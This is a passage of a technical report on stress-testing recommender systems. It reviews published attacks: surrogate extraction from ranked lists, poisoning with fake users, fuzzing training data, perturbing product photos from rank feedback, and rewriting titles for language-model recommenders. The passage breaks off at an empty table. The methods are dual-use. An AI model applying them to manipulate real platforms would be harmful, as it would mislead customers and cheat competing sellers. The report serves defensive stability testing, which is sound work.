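Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition of influence. A data point is influential to the extent that an observer can tell whether it was deleted before training by seeing only some measurement of the trained model, such as its error on a test example. They show that, for training made up of many small steps, a single number μ describes how easy this is. It works like the distance between two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. If a coin toss decides whether the point is deleted,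 an observer can only guess when μ = 0, and is right half the time, but can be right about 69% of the time when μ = 1.

One of their experiments shows how much the randomness matters. They trained a small network twice to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the order of the training data by swapping two images. Existing methods rated one of the images as highly influential when it came early and much less so when it came later. A red team can use the same idea as a simple control by keeping the seed fixed, swapping two records in the training order instead of deleting one, and retraining. If the lists move as far as they did after the deletion, the deletion probably acted as an arbitrary disturbance to training.

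An average over seeds can also hide a difference that matters to an attacker. Panda and colleagues describe two data points with the same average effect. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. Someone who trains once should care more about the first point, and someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should care more about the second. An attacker who can wait through many retrainings of a recommender is in a similar position to the person who trains many times, because the attack may need to work in only one week.

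Estimating μ directly takes hundreds of retrainings. The *F-INE* algorithm approximates it in one run from the model's gradients, so only a tester with full access could use it. Panda and colleagues tested it on classifiers and a language model. A version for ranked lists would need a measurement based on list similarity instead of test error.

The noise floor also affects the search for a worst case, because a tester who tries many changes and keeps the lowest similarity is partly selecting for chance variation. If none of 100 changes matters and their similarities scatter around 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest will typically be about 0.73. That value is a true measurement for the seed used, and it bounds worst-case stability for a platform that always trains from that seed. For a platform that picks a new seed each week, the tester should use fresh seeds to remeasure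 the change that scored lowest, and report the new average.

### What top-10 lists and single ranks leave open

The rival in the earlier threat model sees only ten items at a time, which is enough to compute Jaccard@10 exactly but not RBO.

Suppose the rival sees the same ten items in the same order before and after a change. The first ten depths contribute 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.651, to RBO. At each greater depth d, the overlap is at least 10/d because of these ten items, which adds another 0.204. The remaining 0.144 depends entirely on hidden items, so RBO can lie anywhere from 0.856 to 1.

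In *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, Corsi and Urbano describe these best-case and worst-case bounds and call the gap between them the residual. They add that tied items create further uncertainty because their true order is unknown. In the original camping shop, which ranks by counting purchases, if the stove and lamp tie, the system could list the stove first today and the lamp first tomorrow with no change to the data, so a tester should find out how it breaks ties.

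A tester who puts two identical top-10 lists straight into the RBO formula gets 0.651 and might conclude that a third of the list has changed. Betello and colleagues introduced FRBO to avoid this. When the catalogue is much larger than the list, FRBO adds up the same weighted shares over the k visible places and divides by the highest total that lists of that length can reach:

$$FRBO@k = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{1-p^k}$$

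Identical visible lists now score 1. But FRBO measures only the visible part, so two lists that score 1 may still differ below it.

The seller who watches one product knows even less. If the product keeps its place in the top ten, the other nine items may all be new, so the two lists may share only one of their nineteen distinct items. If the product enters the top ten from below, it must have displaced another item, so Jaccard@10 can be at most 9/11. The table gives the possible range for each observation, assuming a catalogue of thousands of items.

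| Observation before and after the change | Jaccard@10 | RBO (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical top-10 lists | 1 | 0.856 to 1 |
| Two top-10 lists with no items in common | 0 | 0 to 0.254 |
| One product stays in first place | 1/19 to 1 | 0.256 to 1 |
| One product rises from eleventh to tenth | 0 to 9/11 | 0.020 to 0.996 |

To demonstrate instability, the tester should report the top of the range, since the true similarity can't be higher. A rival who replaces someone's whole top ten has shown that the RBO of that person's lists is at most 0.254, even without seeing the rest of the catalogue. A seller whose product rises by one place has shown almost no instability by this measure. When nothing visible moves, the top of the range is 1, so the observation gives no evidence of instability.

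### The average user and the worst-hit user

Averaging over users can conceal severe damage to a minority. Suppose one change replaces the entire top ten for 1,000 of the marketplace's 100,000 customers and leaves the other customers' lists unchanged, while another lowers every customer's similarity to 0.95. The average similarities are 0.99 and 0.95, so a search that minimises the average would select the second change, although the first did far more harm to the people it reached. The harm may also fall on people the recommender already serves poorly. In the 2022 study, users who received inaccurate recommendations tended to have less stable lists.

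A team concerned about this can minimise over users as well as over changes. If s(u, b) is the similarity of user u's lists before and after b, the worst-hit user's stability is

$$W^* = \min_{b \in B}\,\min_{u}\; s(u,b) \;\le\; S^*$$

The inequality holds because the lowest value in a group is never above the group's average. This version suits an outside tester who sees only a few accounts, because the lowest similarity among them is an upper bound on W\*. The worst-hit user on the platform has a similarity at least that low.

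W\* is very sensitive to noise. Among 100,000 users, retraining with a new seed may replace someone's whole top ten, which would make W\* 0 without any attack. An inside team can instead use a low percentile, such as the similarity that 99% of users exceed, and compare its value after the attack with its value between two seeds. If reseeding alone gives 0.40 and the attack gives 0.38, the attack has added little. If reseeding gives 0.70 and the attack still gives 0.38, the attack has hurt a group of users whom the average would have hidden.

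## Testing from ranked lists alone

A rank-only tester can calculate Jaccard@10 from the lists they see, but first they need to find a change worth measuring. Guessing is slow because the marketplace's rival sees the results of only about thirteen retrainings in three months. Published research offers three ways to make better use of them. The rival can train a surrogate model that imitates the target and look for damaging changes on the surrogate. It can run an attack program that learns from the target's response to each attempt. Or it can work out which records influence many lists, change those, and compare the lists before and after.

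The choice of method depends mainly on whether queries or retrainings are scarcer. A surrogate takes many queries to build, but the tester can then try thousands of changes on their own computer and use a retraining only for the best one. Learning from feedback takes one retraining per attempt, or one query if the changes act at inference time. Picking influential records takes few queries and few retrainings, but it requires data that an outsider rarely has.

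### Training a surrogate on returned lists

Researchers had already copied image and text classifiers by querying them. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to recommenders. The attacker has no access to training data, popularity figures or model parameters, but can send the recommender any sequence of items and receive its 100 highest-ranked predictions for the next item. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the recommender's architecture.

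The attacker needs histories to send, and sequences of random items look nothing like real ones. Yue and colleagues instead build histories from the target's recommendations. They send a single random item as a history, draw one item from the returned list, add it to the history and send the longer version. They repeat this until the history has 50 items, or 200 for one dataset, and save the list returned at every step. Each history, paired with its list, becomes a training example for the surrogate.

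The usual way to copy a model is to train the copy to reproduce the original's probabilities, but ranked lists don't contain any. Yue and colleagues therefore use a loss that needs only the order. Let $s_j$ be the surrogate's score for the item in place j of a returned list of length k, and let $n_j$ be its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\; s_{j+1}-s_j+\lambda_1) \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\; n_j-s_j+\lambda_2)$$

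The first part penalises the surrogate unless it scores each listed item at least λ₁ above the next one. The second part penalises it unless it scores each listed item at least λ₂ above a random item. Suppose the marketplace returns stove, lamp and mat, in that order, the surrogate scores them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, and λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.5 and 1. The lamp should score at least 0.5 below the stove but scores 0.3 above it, so the penalty for that pair is 0.8. The lamp scores 1.3 above the mat, which is more than λ₁ requires, so that pair adds no penalty and the first part averages 0.40 over the two pairs. If every random item scores 0.2, only the mat misses the second margin, by 0.2, and the second part averages 0.07 over the three items. Training then raises the scores of the stove and the mat and lowers the lamp's.

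Yue and colleagues check the surrogate by calculating Agreement@10, the share of the target's top ten that also appears in the surrogate's top ten. Seven shared items give an Agreement@10 of 0.7 and a Jaccard@10 of 0.54.

They tested three targets: NARM (a recurrent network with attention), SASRec, and BERT4Rec (which reads a history in both directions). The datasets, with average interactions per user, were MovieLens 1M (3,416 films, 166 interactions), Steam (13,046 games, 13 interactions) and Amazon Beauty (54,542 products, 9 interactions). The table gives Agreement@10 for 5,000 generated histories. It also includes results from the 2026 paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose attack appends items to a user's history.

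| Dataset | Target | Random histories (2021) | Target's own suggestions (2021) | Baseline (2026) | New loss (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | NARM | 0.605 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| MovieLens 1M | SASRec | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.724 |
| MovieLens 1M | BERT4Rec | 0.488 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.631 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
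| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.490 | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.721 |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.511 | 0.425 | 0.381 | 0.468 |
| Beauty | SASRec | 0.213 | 0.357 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.043 | 0.291 | 0.342 | 0.362 |

Histories built from the target's suggestions produced the better surrogate in eight of the nine 2021 comparisons. Measuring accuracy alone would have hidden most of the difference. On MovieLens, a surrogate of NARM trained on random histories ranked the user's actual next item in the top ten, against 100 random alternatives, 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the target. Yet the two models' top-ten lists shared only about six items.

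Agreement was lowest on Beauty, where most products have very few buyers. When Yue and colleagues raised the minimum number of interactions per user and item from five to eight, agreement for SASRec rose from 0.651 to 0.791. The stricter minimum also shrinks the catalogue, which may account for part of the rise. Not knowing the target's architecture matters less than one might expect. Averaged over all three targets and datasets, agreement was 0.597 for NARM surrogates, 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

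The budget of 5,000 counts whole histories, and Yue and colleagues record a list at every step of each one, which makes about 250,000 lists for Steam or Beauty and a million for MovieLens. The marketplace's rival, with 1,000 queries a day, would need about eight months to collect 250,000. By then the platform would have retrained about 35 times, so the surrogate would imitate a mixture of models that are no longer in use. Yue and colleagues found that agreement rises quickly with the first queries and then levels off, so a tester may be able to stop well before using the full budget.

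Zhang, Li and colleagues generate histories in the same way but add to the loss. The 2021 loss penalises a swap of first and second place no more than a swap of the last two places. The newer method also turns the returned list into a probability distribution, which the surrogate learns to match:

$$p_j \propto \exp\left(\alpha^{\,j-1}/\tau\right)$$

With their settings of α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, first place gets about 1.6 times the weight of tenth place and 6.7 times that of hundredth. They justify the formula by the psychology of attention, since people look mostly at the top of a list. But agreement for NARM on MovieLens fell from 0.757 to about 0.69 with α at 0.7, which concentrates the weight differences near the top. The higher setting may work better because it uses more of the list, whereas at 0.7 all places below about the tenth have almost the same weight, so the distribution contains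 hardly any information about their order.

The improvement over the 2021 method is also hard to judge. Four of the nine baseline results match the figures from Yue and colleagues to three decimals on every measure, although the targets in the two papers differ in accuracy. The 2026 paper probably reuses these results, in which case it compares surrogates of different targets. For BERT4Rec on Steam, agreement is 0.607 instead of 0.667, although the other three measures match. The lower figure roughly doubles the apparent gain.

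Outsiders can copy other recommenders besides sequential models. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate for collaborative filtering that estimates how close together the recommender places different items. They used it to promote chosen items and to degrade recommendations in general. The second use is much closer to a stability test.

A surrogate cannot replace the target for measuring S(b). An agreement of 0.662 for SASRec on MovieLens 1M corresponds to a Jaccard@10 of roughly 0.5. Betello and colleagues found a Jaccard@20 of 0.569 between two SASRec models that differed only in their random seed. The studies prepared the data differently and used different list lengths, but the surrogate seems to resemble the target about as closely as a reseeded copy would. A change that halves the similarity of the surrogate's lists sets an upper bound on the surrogate's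 worst-case stability. To get a bound for the target, the tester must make the same change to the target and compare its own lists.

### Transfer from the surrogate to the target

Transfer is the extent to which an attack built on the surrogate also works on the target. Yue and colleagues measured it by appending a few items to each user's history to promote another item, ten for MovieLens and two for the other datasets. They used the surrogate's gradients to choose the items. They then repeated the attack using the target itself instead of the surrogate, as if the attacker had stolen the target. For NARM, the attack built on the surrogate was 94.8% as effective as the attack built on the target on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty.

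Agreement does not predict these results well. For NARM, it was almost the same on MovieLens (0.747) and Steam (0.722), but transfer was far worse on Steam. The number of appended items may explain some of the gap. Better agreement also only slightly improved the 2026 paper's attack on BERT4Rec, where the new loss alone raised the success rate on MovieLens from 0.817 to 0.837.

Yue and colleagues also added fake user profiles equal to 1% of the users and retrained the target once. On the Beauty dataset, the promoted items' average NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240. These scores come from ranking each promoted item against 100 random others, so they overstate how often it would reach a real top ten. The stolen model was no better than the surrogate in this test, and Yue and colleagues suspect that the limiting factor was the method for writing fake profiles rather than how faithful the surrogate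 was.

All these attacks promote items. A stability tester could keep the surrogate but search for the change that most reduces the similarity between its lists before and after the change. The tester would still have to show that such changes transfer to the real recommender.

Xie and colleagues try to improve transfer when the attacker doesn't know which model the platform uses. Their method, SharpAP, builds on existing attacks that tune fake users to one surrogate. As their earlier test showed, those attacks lose much of their effect on other models. SharpAP repeats three steps:

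1. Train the surrogate on the real data plus the current fake users.
2. Shift the surrogate's parameters a small distance in the direction that weakens the attack most.
3. Adjust the fake users so that the attack works on the shifted model.

If F is the fake data, θ\*(F) the surrogate's parameters after training on it, and Δ the shift, the whole problem is

$$\min_{F}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(F)+\Delta\big)$$

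The attack loss is low when the promoted items rank high. SharpAP uses a single gradient to estimate the worst shift, so it adds only about 5% to the running time.

In the main MovieLens 1M experiment, the attacker added 60 fake users with up to 38 items each. The surrogate model was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, and the platform used either WRMF or one of four other models. The table gives the share of real users who had at least one of five promoted items in their top twenty. RevAdv is the existing attack that SharpAP modifies.

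| Platform's model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP | Gain over RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 15% |

As intended, the gains are larger on the models that differ from the surrogate. The gain on WRMF, the surrogate, is no larger than the variation between runs. Xie and colleagues also cite increases of 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF, but those compare SharpAP with no attack. In absolute terms, an extra 1.4% of users see a promoted item when BPR is attacked.

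Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a mathematical bound, which assumes that the platform's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. This is doubtful even when both are matrix factorisation models, because rotating all the user and item vectors together can change the parameters greatly without changing any score or recommendation. The experiments are better evidence for SharpAP, but in them the attacker has the real users' interactions. A rank-only tester would have to train on generated histories instead, which Xie and colleagues did not test.

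The "worst case" in SharpAP refers to models, not to changes in the data. It is the model near the surrogate on which the attack works least well. Worst-case stability concerns one fixed recommender and the change that damages it most. The two can favour different changes, as in this example with three models that the platform might be using:

| Change | Similarity on model A | Similarity on model B | Similarity on model C |
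|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| b₂ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

A tester who doesn't know the model and reasons as SharpAP does will choose b₂, because it does reasonable damage whichever model the platform uses. If the platform uses model A, the tester will report a similarity of 0.80, although b₁ would have reduced it to 0.50. SharpAP can help an outsider find a change that works, but it doesn't search for the lowest similarity on the target.

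### Learning from feedback

An attack program can experiment on the target instead of imitating it. The program adds some fake activity, observes how the recommendations change and adjusts its next attempt. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early framework of this kind for poisoning recommenders whose algorithms the attacker can't see. Such programs usually need many attempts, and the rival has only about thirteen. LOKI, the method in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), therefore trains its program on a simulated recommender and relies on transfer to the real one. Yue and colleagues object that LOKI assumes access to the complete interaction data. Their comparison included a simple program that learned from the promoted items' ranks. It performed worse with fake users than with items appended to histories, and sometimes left the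 promoted items ranked lower than before.

### Influence-guided fuzzing

The third approach is the only one of the three designed to test stability. It uses fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs. In *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing*, Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues (2019) fuzz the training data. They use MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5, so there are about eight million ways to add a single rating. They narrow the choice by estimating which parts of the data influence the recommendations most.

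The researchers identify influential parts of the data by comparing the model's top-10 lists with the ratings it learned from, without looking inside the model. A user counts as influential, for example, if films they rated appear in many other people's lists. A rating value counts as influential if many recommended films have an average rating close to it. Similar counts cover items and attributes such as genre. The researchers then add, remove or alter a few ratings around the most or least influential parts, retrain the recommender and compare the new lists with the old ones. Their main measure is the share of users whose first-ranked film drops out of the top ten.

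They tested four recommenders with sets of 1, 10 and 100 changes, generating 100 sets for each combination, and used randomly chosen changes as a baseline. The most striking result was for FunkSVD, a form of matrix factorisation. Adding ten ratings to films with an average close to 5, the most influential value, made 44% of users lose their first-ranked film. A film with an average so close to 5 has probably received very few ratings, so one more can change its average considerably.

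Shriver and colleagues describe this as a 40,000-fold increase over random changes. The random figure was 0.000011, which amounts to one user losing one film once across 943 users and 100 sets. Because the ratio depends on that single event, 44% is the more useful number. Losing one film from a top ten means a Jaccard@10 of at most 9/11, so average similarity was at most 0.92. The 44% is an average over 100 sets, so the most damaging set did at least as much harm, and reporting that set would give a tighter bound on worst-case stability.

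The best strategy depends on the algorithm, so Shriver and colleagues also tried a mixture that alternates among four ways of adding ratings, for testers who don't know the algorithm. The table gives the share of users who lost their first-ranked film.

| Recommender | 10 random additions | 10 mixed additions | 100 random additions | 100 mixed additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-User | 0.30% | 3.56% | 3.13% | 25.78% |
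| Item-Item | 0.24% | 0.02% | 2.67% | 0.87% |
| FunkSVD | 0.001% | 13.07% | 5.34% | 76.90% |
| LightFM | 1.15% | 1.25% | 1.09% | 1.77% |

The losses in the LightFM row look like training noise. About 1.1% of users lost their first film whether the researchers added 10 random ratings or 100, as we would expect if retraining alone caused most of the losses. If so, the mixed additions account for only the difference between 1.1% and 1.77%.

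Shriver and colleagues' method needs far more than ranked lists, although they call the unknown algorithm a black box. The tester must be able to read and edit the complete training data and retrain the recommender on demand. In this report's terms, that is gray-box access, which a platform's own testers are most likely to have. The marketplace's rival doesn't have it, but can still use the idea of mixing several kinds of change, within the limits of its own accounts. It can infer little about its own likely results from the percentages in the table.

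### When no list changes

If the rival adds its fake customers and every list it checks stays the same, the recommender may be stable, or the test may have failed for some other reason.

The simplest possibility is that the platform hasn't retrained yet. To check, the rival can submit the same reference histories every day, starting before the attack. If the system has no random element, each history should return the same list until the platform updates the model. If none of the lists has changed since the attack, the platform probably hasn't retrained, so the attack's changes remain untested. A general shift in the lists suggests an update, though the platform may have removed the fake customers from the data before retraining.

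If the attack works on the surrogate but not on the target, this suggests that the surrogate is a poor copy. The tester can confirm this by setting aside some of the target's lists before training and measuring how closely the surrogate's lists agree with them. Yue and colleagues measured agreement on real users' histories, which an outsider doesn't have. Testing on generated histories may make the surrogate look better than it is, because it was trained on histories of the same kind. If the attack also fails on the surrogate, the problem may be the search method, and more queries won't necessarily help.

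To find out whether more queries would improve the surrogate, the tester can train one version on half of the collected lists and another on all of them. If the second agrees with the target noticeably better, more queries should help. If both agree with it equally poorly, the cause is more likely to be the surrogate's architecture or a catalogue full of rarely bought items.

Truncated lists can hide a real effect. If the surrogate predicts that an item will climb from 900th place to 40th, a tester who sees only ten items should expect to see no change. In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, an attack on BERT4Rec left the least popular Steam games at 0.000 on NDCG@10, a measure that ignores everything below tenth place, but raised the most popular games from 0.311 to 0.714. The tester should therefore look for predicted changes near the visible cut-off, or request longer lists where the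 interface allows it.

Stability is the more plausible explanation if the reference lists confirm an update, the surrogate agrees well with the target on fresh histories, and the surrogate predicted changes that the tester should have been able to see. Even then, the result covers only the changes the tester tried. In the fuzzing study, ratings added by the mixed strategy disturbed the Item-Item recommender less than random additions did, so a tester who tried only the mixed strategy's additions might have called it stable. But when Shriver and colleagues lowered existing ratings by the most influential user, the recommender became 13.4 times as unstable as when they lowered ratings at random.

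## Testing from the rank of one item

A rival with a query interface can collect ranked lists but can't change any product page, whereas a seller can change their own product's page, even if they then see only its rank. Shops and video sites with millions of items usually rely on suppliers for the photos, thumbnails and descriptions that their recommenders may use as inputs.

The seller could upload random variations of a photo and keep whichever ranks highest. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) developed a more efficient search in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. They ran the same task at four levels of access, from the model's parameters down to the top 1% of the ranking, which shows how much an attacker loses with each reduction in access.

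### Splitting the gradient

Recommenders that use images usually pass each photo through a public image classifier, such as ResNet, and keep the feature vector it computes just before its final output. In ResNet, this vector has 2,048 entries. The recommender learns only how to combine these features with data about the user to produce a score.

Let p be the photo's pixels, f its feature vector and s the product's score for one user. A white-box attacker computes the gradient ∂s/∂p, which gives the effect on the score of making each pixel slightly brighter. They then shift every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, and repeat:

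$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial p^t}\right)$$

The seller can't compute this gradient because it depends on the recommender's parameters. However, the chain rule splits the effect of each pixel $p_j$ into two factors for every feature $f_m$, and adds up their products:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j} = \sum_{m=1}^{2048} \frac{\partial f_m}{\partial p_j}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_m}$$

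The factors $\partial f_m/\partial p_j$ describe how each pixel affects each feature, and anyone can calculate them from the public classifier. The only unknown is $\partial s/\partial f$, the effect of the 2,048 features on the score. According to Cohen and colleagues, attacks that estimate the effect of every pixel directly need at least tens of thousands of queries.

To estimate ∂s/∂f, the attacker makes random variants of the photo, all nearly identical to the original. For each variant, they calculate the change in the features with the public classifier, upload the photo and observe the change in the score. Small changes have a nearly linear effect, so each variant gives one equation. If the rows of ΔF are the feature changes, Δs lists the score changes and x stands for ∂s/∂f, then

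$$\Delta F\, x = \Delta s$$

With 2,048 variants this system would have a single solution, but every variant requires an upload. Cohen and colleagues use only 32 in their main experiment, so infinitely many solutions fit the observations. They choose the shortest, which amounts to assuming that the score doesn't respond to any direction the variants left untested. If the feature changes pointed in random directions, 32 of them would capture about √(32/2048), or one eighth, of the true gradient's length, and the estimate would be about 83° off. Moving the features along this estimate would still raise the score, but much more slowly than moving them along the true gradient.

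### Replacing scores with positions

Most shops show positions but not scores. If variant k puts the product in place $r_k$ in a catalogue of N items, Cohen and colleagues substitute

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{r_k}{N}$$

and solve the same system. The formula treats every place as worth the same amount of score. Scores across a whole catalogue are not spread so evenly, but the variants are almost the same photo, so their scores should fall within a very narrow interval. Cohen and colleagues assume that scores are uniformly distributed within that interval.

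The attacker doesn't know where the interval begins or how wide it is, but the attack requires neither value. The system uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Multiplying every score by a positive constant rescales x without changing the sign of any pixel's gradient, and the attack uses only the signs. For the same reason, the attacker doesn't need to know N.

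The method also needs the product's exact place in the full catalogue, the same image classifier that the platform uses, and a recommender that doesn't change between uploads. Cohen and colleagues compared a version based on the uniform assumption with one that used the actual spread of the scores and assumed a bell curve. The uniform version worked better, even though it used less information.

Positions can still give a misleading picture of the scores. Suppose a seller's lamp is in 40th place with a score of 0.7000. Thirty products have scores between 0.7010 and 0.7020, and the next one up has 0.7200. The seller tries three photos, each of which increases a different feature by the same amount:

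| Photo | Score | Rise in score | Place | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7000 | | 40th | |
| A | 0.7005 | 0.0005 | 40th | 0 |
| B | 0.7030 | 0.0030 | 10th | 30 |
| C | 0.7150 | 0.0150 | 10th | 30 |

Photo A raises the item's score, but not enough to pass the next item, so it seems to have no effect. Photo B moves the item up 30 places because many items have scores close together in that range. Photo C raises the score five times as much as Photo B, but the item reaches the same rank.

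These errors can make the attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel increases B's feature by two units and reduces C's by one. The true effect on the score is 2 × 0.0030 − 0.0150, or −0.0090, so the seller should darken the pixel. But the effect measured in places is 2 × 30 − 30, or +30, so the attack will brighten it.

A seller could avoid assuming equal spacing by using only the order of the variants. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, take two random variants and step in the direction from the worse one to the better one. They prove that this improves the objective on average if the function is smooth and both the variations and the step are small enough. With more variants, they average over all the pairs whose order they know. Because the method uses only the order, stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't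 affect it. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (2025) also notes this advantage of rank-based methods. The method still can't separate photos B and C, which tie for tenth place.

Tang and colleagues also consider an observer who learns the order of only the best k variants. Adding variants then reduces the estimate's noise only up to a limit, which depends on k. A seller whose weaker variants drop out of the visible list faces a similar limit.

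Finding an accurate direction takes far more than 32 variants. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) studies variants that come in exactly opposite pairs. To get within an angle ε of the true gradient in d dimensions, a tester who compares only the two members of each pair needs on the order of d/ε evaluations. Ranking all the variants together can reduce this to about d + √(d/ε), if the function's curvature is similar in all directions or weak relative to its slope. For 2,048 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6°), that is roughly 20,500 evaluations with pairs and 2,200 with a full ranking, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These figures are only a rough guide, because a seller can't produce photos with exactly opposite feature changes. The attack by Cohen and colleagues can use fewer variants because it repeats a rough step many times.

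### Results at each level of access

Cohen and colleagues attacked two recommenders, VBPR and DeepStyle, using Amazon data on clothing (127,055 users and 455,412 items) and electronics (176,607 users and 224,852 items). DeepStyle also uses product categories. They chose 100 random pairs of a user and a product to promote. The attacker knows the user's history and creates an account with the same history, so the product's rank in that account's list shows its rank in the user's list.

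Each attack took 20 steps with 32 variants per step, or 640 uploads in total. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because noise then started to show, mainly against white backgrounds. Average similarity to the original photo, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. Each step changed a pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, so no pixel in the final photo differed from the original by more than 20 levels. A stability test could apply the same 20-level limit.

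Each cell below gives the share of products that reached first place, followed by the share that reached the top 20. Before the attack, both shares were close to zero.

| Data and recommender | Parameters | Scores | Full ranking | Top 1% of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
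| Electronics, VBPR | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Electronics, DeepStyle | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

The attack worked almost as well with positions as with scores. The largest difference was five products out of 100, and sometimes the rank-only attack did better. With hundreds of thousands of items, a product usually has many others with similar scores, which probably makes its position a fairly precise measure of its score. Estimating the gradient from 32 variants instead of computing it from the parameters weakened the attack much more.

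The attack worked even when images contributed little to the model's accuracy. Adding images improved accuracy by only 2% on electronics, compared with 23% on clothing. Yet more than a quarter of the electronics products reached the top 20 when the attacker saw the full ranking. Simply replacing a product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category moved the product up thousands of places on average, but hardly ever into the top 20.

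An attacker who sees only the top 1% still sees 4,554 places for clothing, far more than most shops display. A product outside those places gives them nothing to measure. Cohen and colleagues solve this with a helper account, which has the target user's n purchases plus one extra item that brings the product into view. If every purchase contributes equally, then

$$g_{\text{target}} = \frac{(n+1)\,g_{\text{helper}} - g_{\text{extra}}}{n}$$

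where each g is the value of ∂s/∂f for one account, and the "extra" account has bought only the extra item. The attacker first improves the photo for that account until the product rises high enough in the helper's list.

On electronics with VBPR, this attack put 47% of products in first place, compared with 14% for the attack that used the full ranking and 45% for the one that used the parameters. Cohen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the preliminary steps may have given the photo a head start. In any case, an attacker who sees the full ranking could run this same attack by ignoring most of the ranking and using helper accounts, so the 14% reflects a weaker search rather than a limit on what the full ranking makes possible.

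Using more variants per step doesn't always help. With 64 variants, the rank-based attack on clothing moved about half the products into the top 20 after 8 steps and 512 uploads. With 16 variants, it took 15 steps but only 240 uploads, and the photo was noisier. With 2,048 variants, the attack failed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the exact solution overfits, matching one random set of variants too closely to apply to others.

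The seller in the earlier threat model looks up the product once a day, so 640 uploads would take 21 months and 240 would take eight, but the marketplace retrains every week.

### One photo for many users

A seller would usually want a product to rank higher for many customers, but a single photo has to work for all of them. Cohen and colleagues created 200 accounts with one random purchase each and improved the photo for each account in turn. This failed because a change that helped with one account often hurt with many others. They did better when they focused on accounts that already ranked the product fairly high. When the attacker saw only the top 1% of each ranking, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users.

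Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, found a similar conflict when they edited image and text features together. They attacked VBPR with full access and calculated how much each user influenced the direction of each edit. The users who most influenced the image edit were mostly not the ones who most influenced the text edit. Attacks aimed at either group raised the product's hit rate more than an attack aimed at all users. The attacks changed the feature vectors directly, which a seller can't do, so the results don't show what an uploaded photo and description would achieve.

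### Edits to titles and descriptions

Sellers can also edit the item text that recommenders built on language models use. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed a few words in the titles of Amazon products without retraining the recommender. On RecFormer, which represents items by their text, the average share of users who had a target beauty product in their top 50 rose from 0.46% to 2.84%. The most effective method replaced an average of 3.7 words per title with similar ones and needed about 104 queries per product. With one product in ten retitled, the accuracy measure NDCG@10 fell only from 0.01258 to 0.01224.

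The attack depended on feedback from the recommender. Adding words such as "best" or "amazing" without querying it lowered exposure or left it unchanged. The edited titles also worked on another recommender only if it used the same underlying language model. The feedback consisted of the model's output scores, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test what a seller could do knowing only an item's rank.

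*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) defines a black-box attacker as someone who can obtain a ranked list or the rank of a specific item. Its white-box attacker is a platform that red-teams its own recommender to estimate its worst-case stability. The attack uses a language model trained to write product descriptions, first on ordinary descriptions and then with a penalty whenever a target product's score for a user does not exceed that user's highest score by a set margin. The white-box version uses the recommender's own gradients, and the black-box version uses those of a surrogate.

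The table gives the average rank of the target books across all users, where a lower number is better for the attacker. OPT and POINTER are the two language models that wrote the descriptions.

| Recommender | Original text | OPT, white-box | OPT, black-box | POINTER, white-box | POINTER, black-box |
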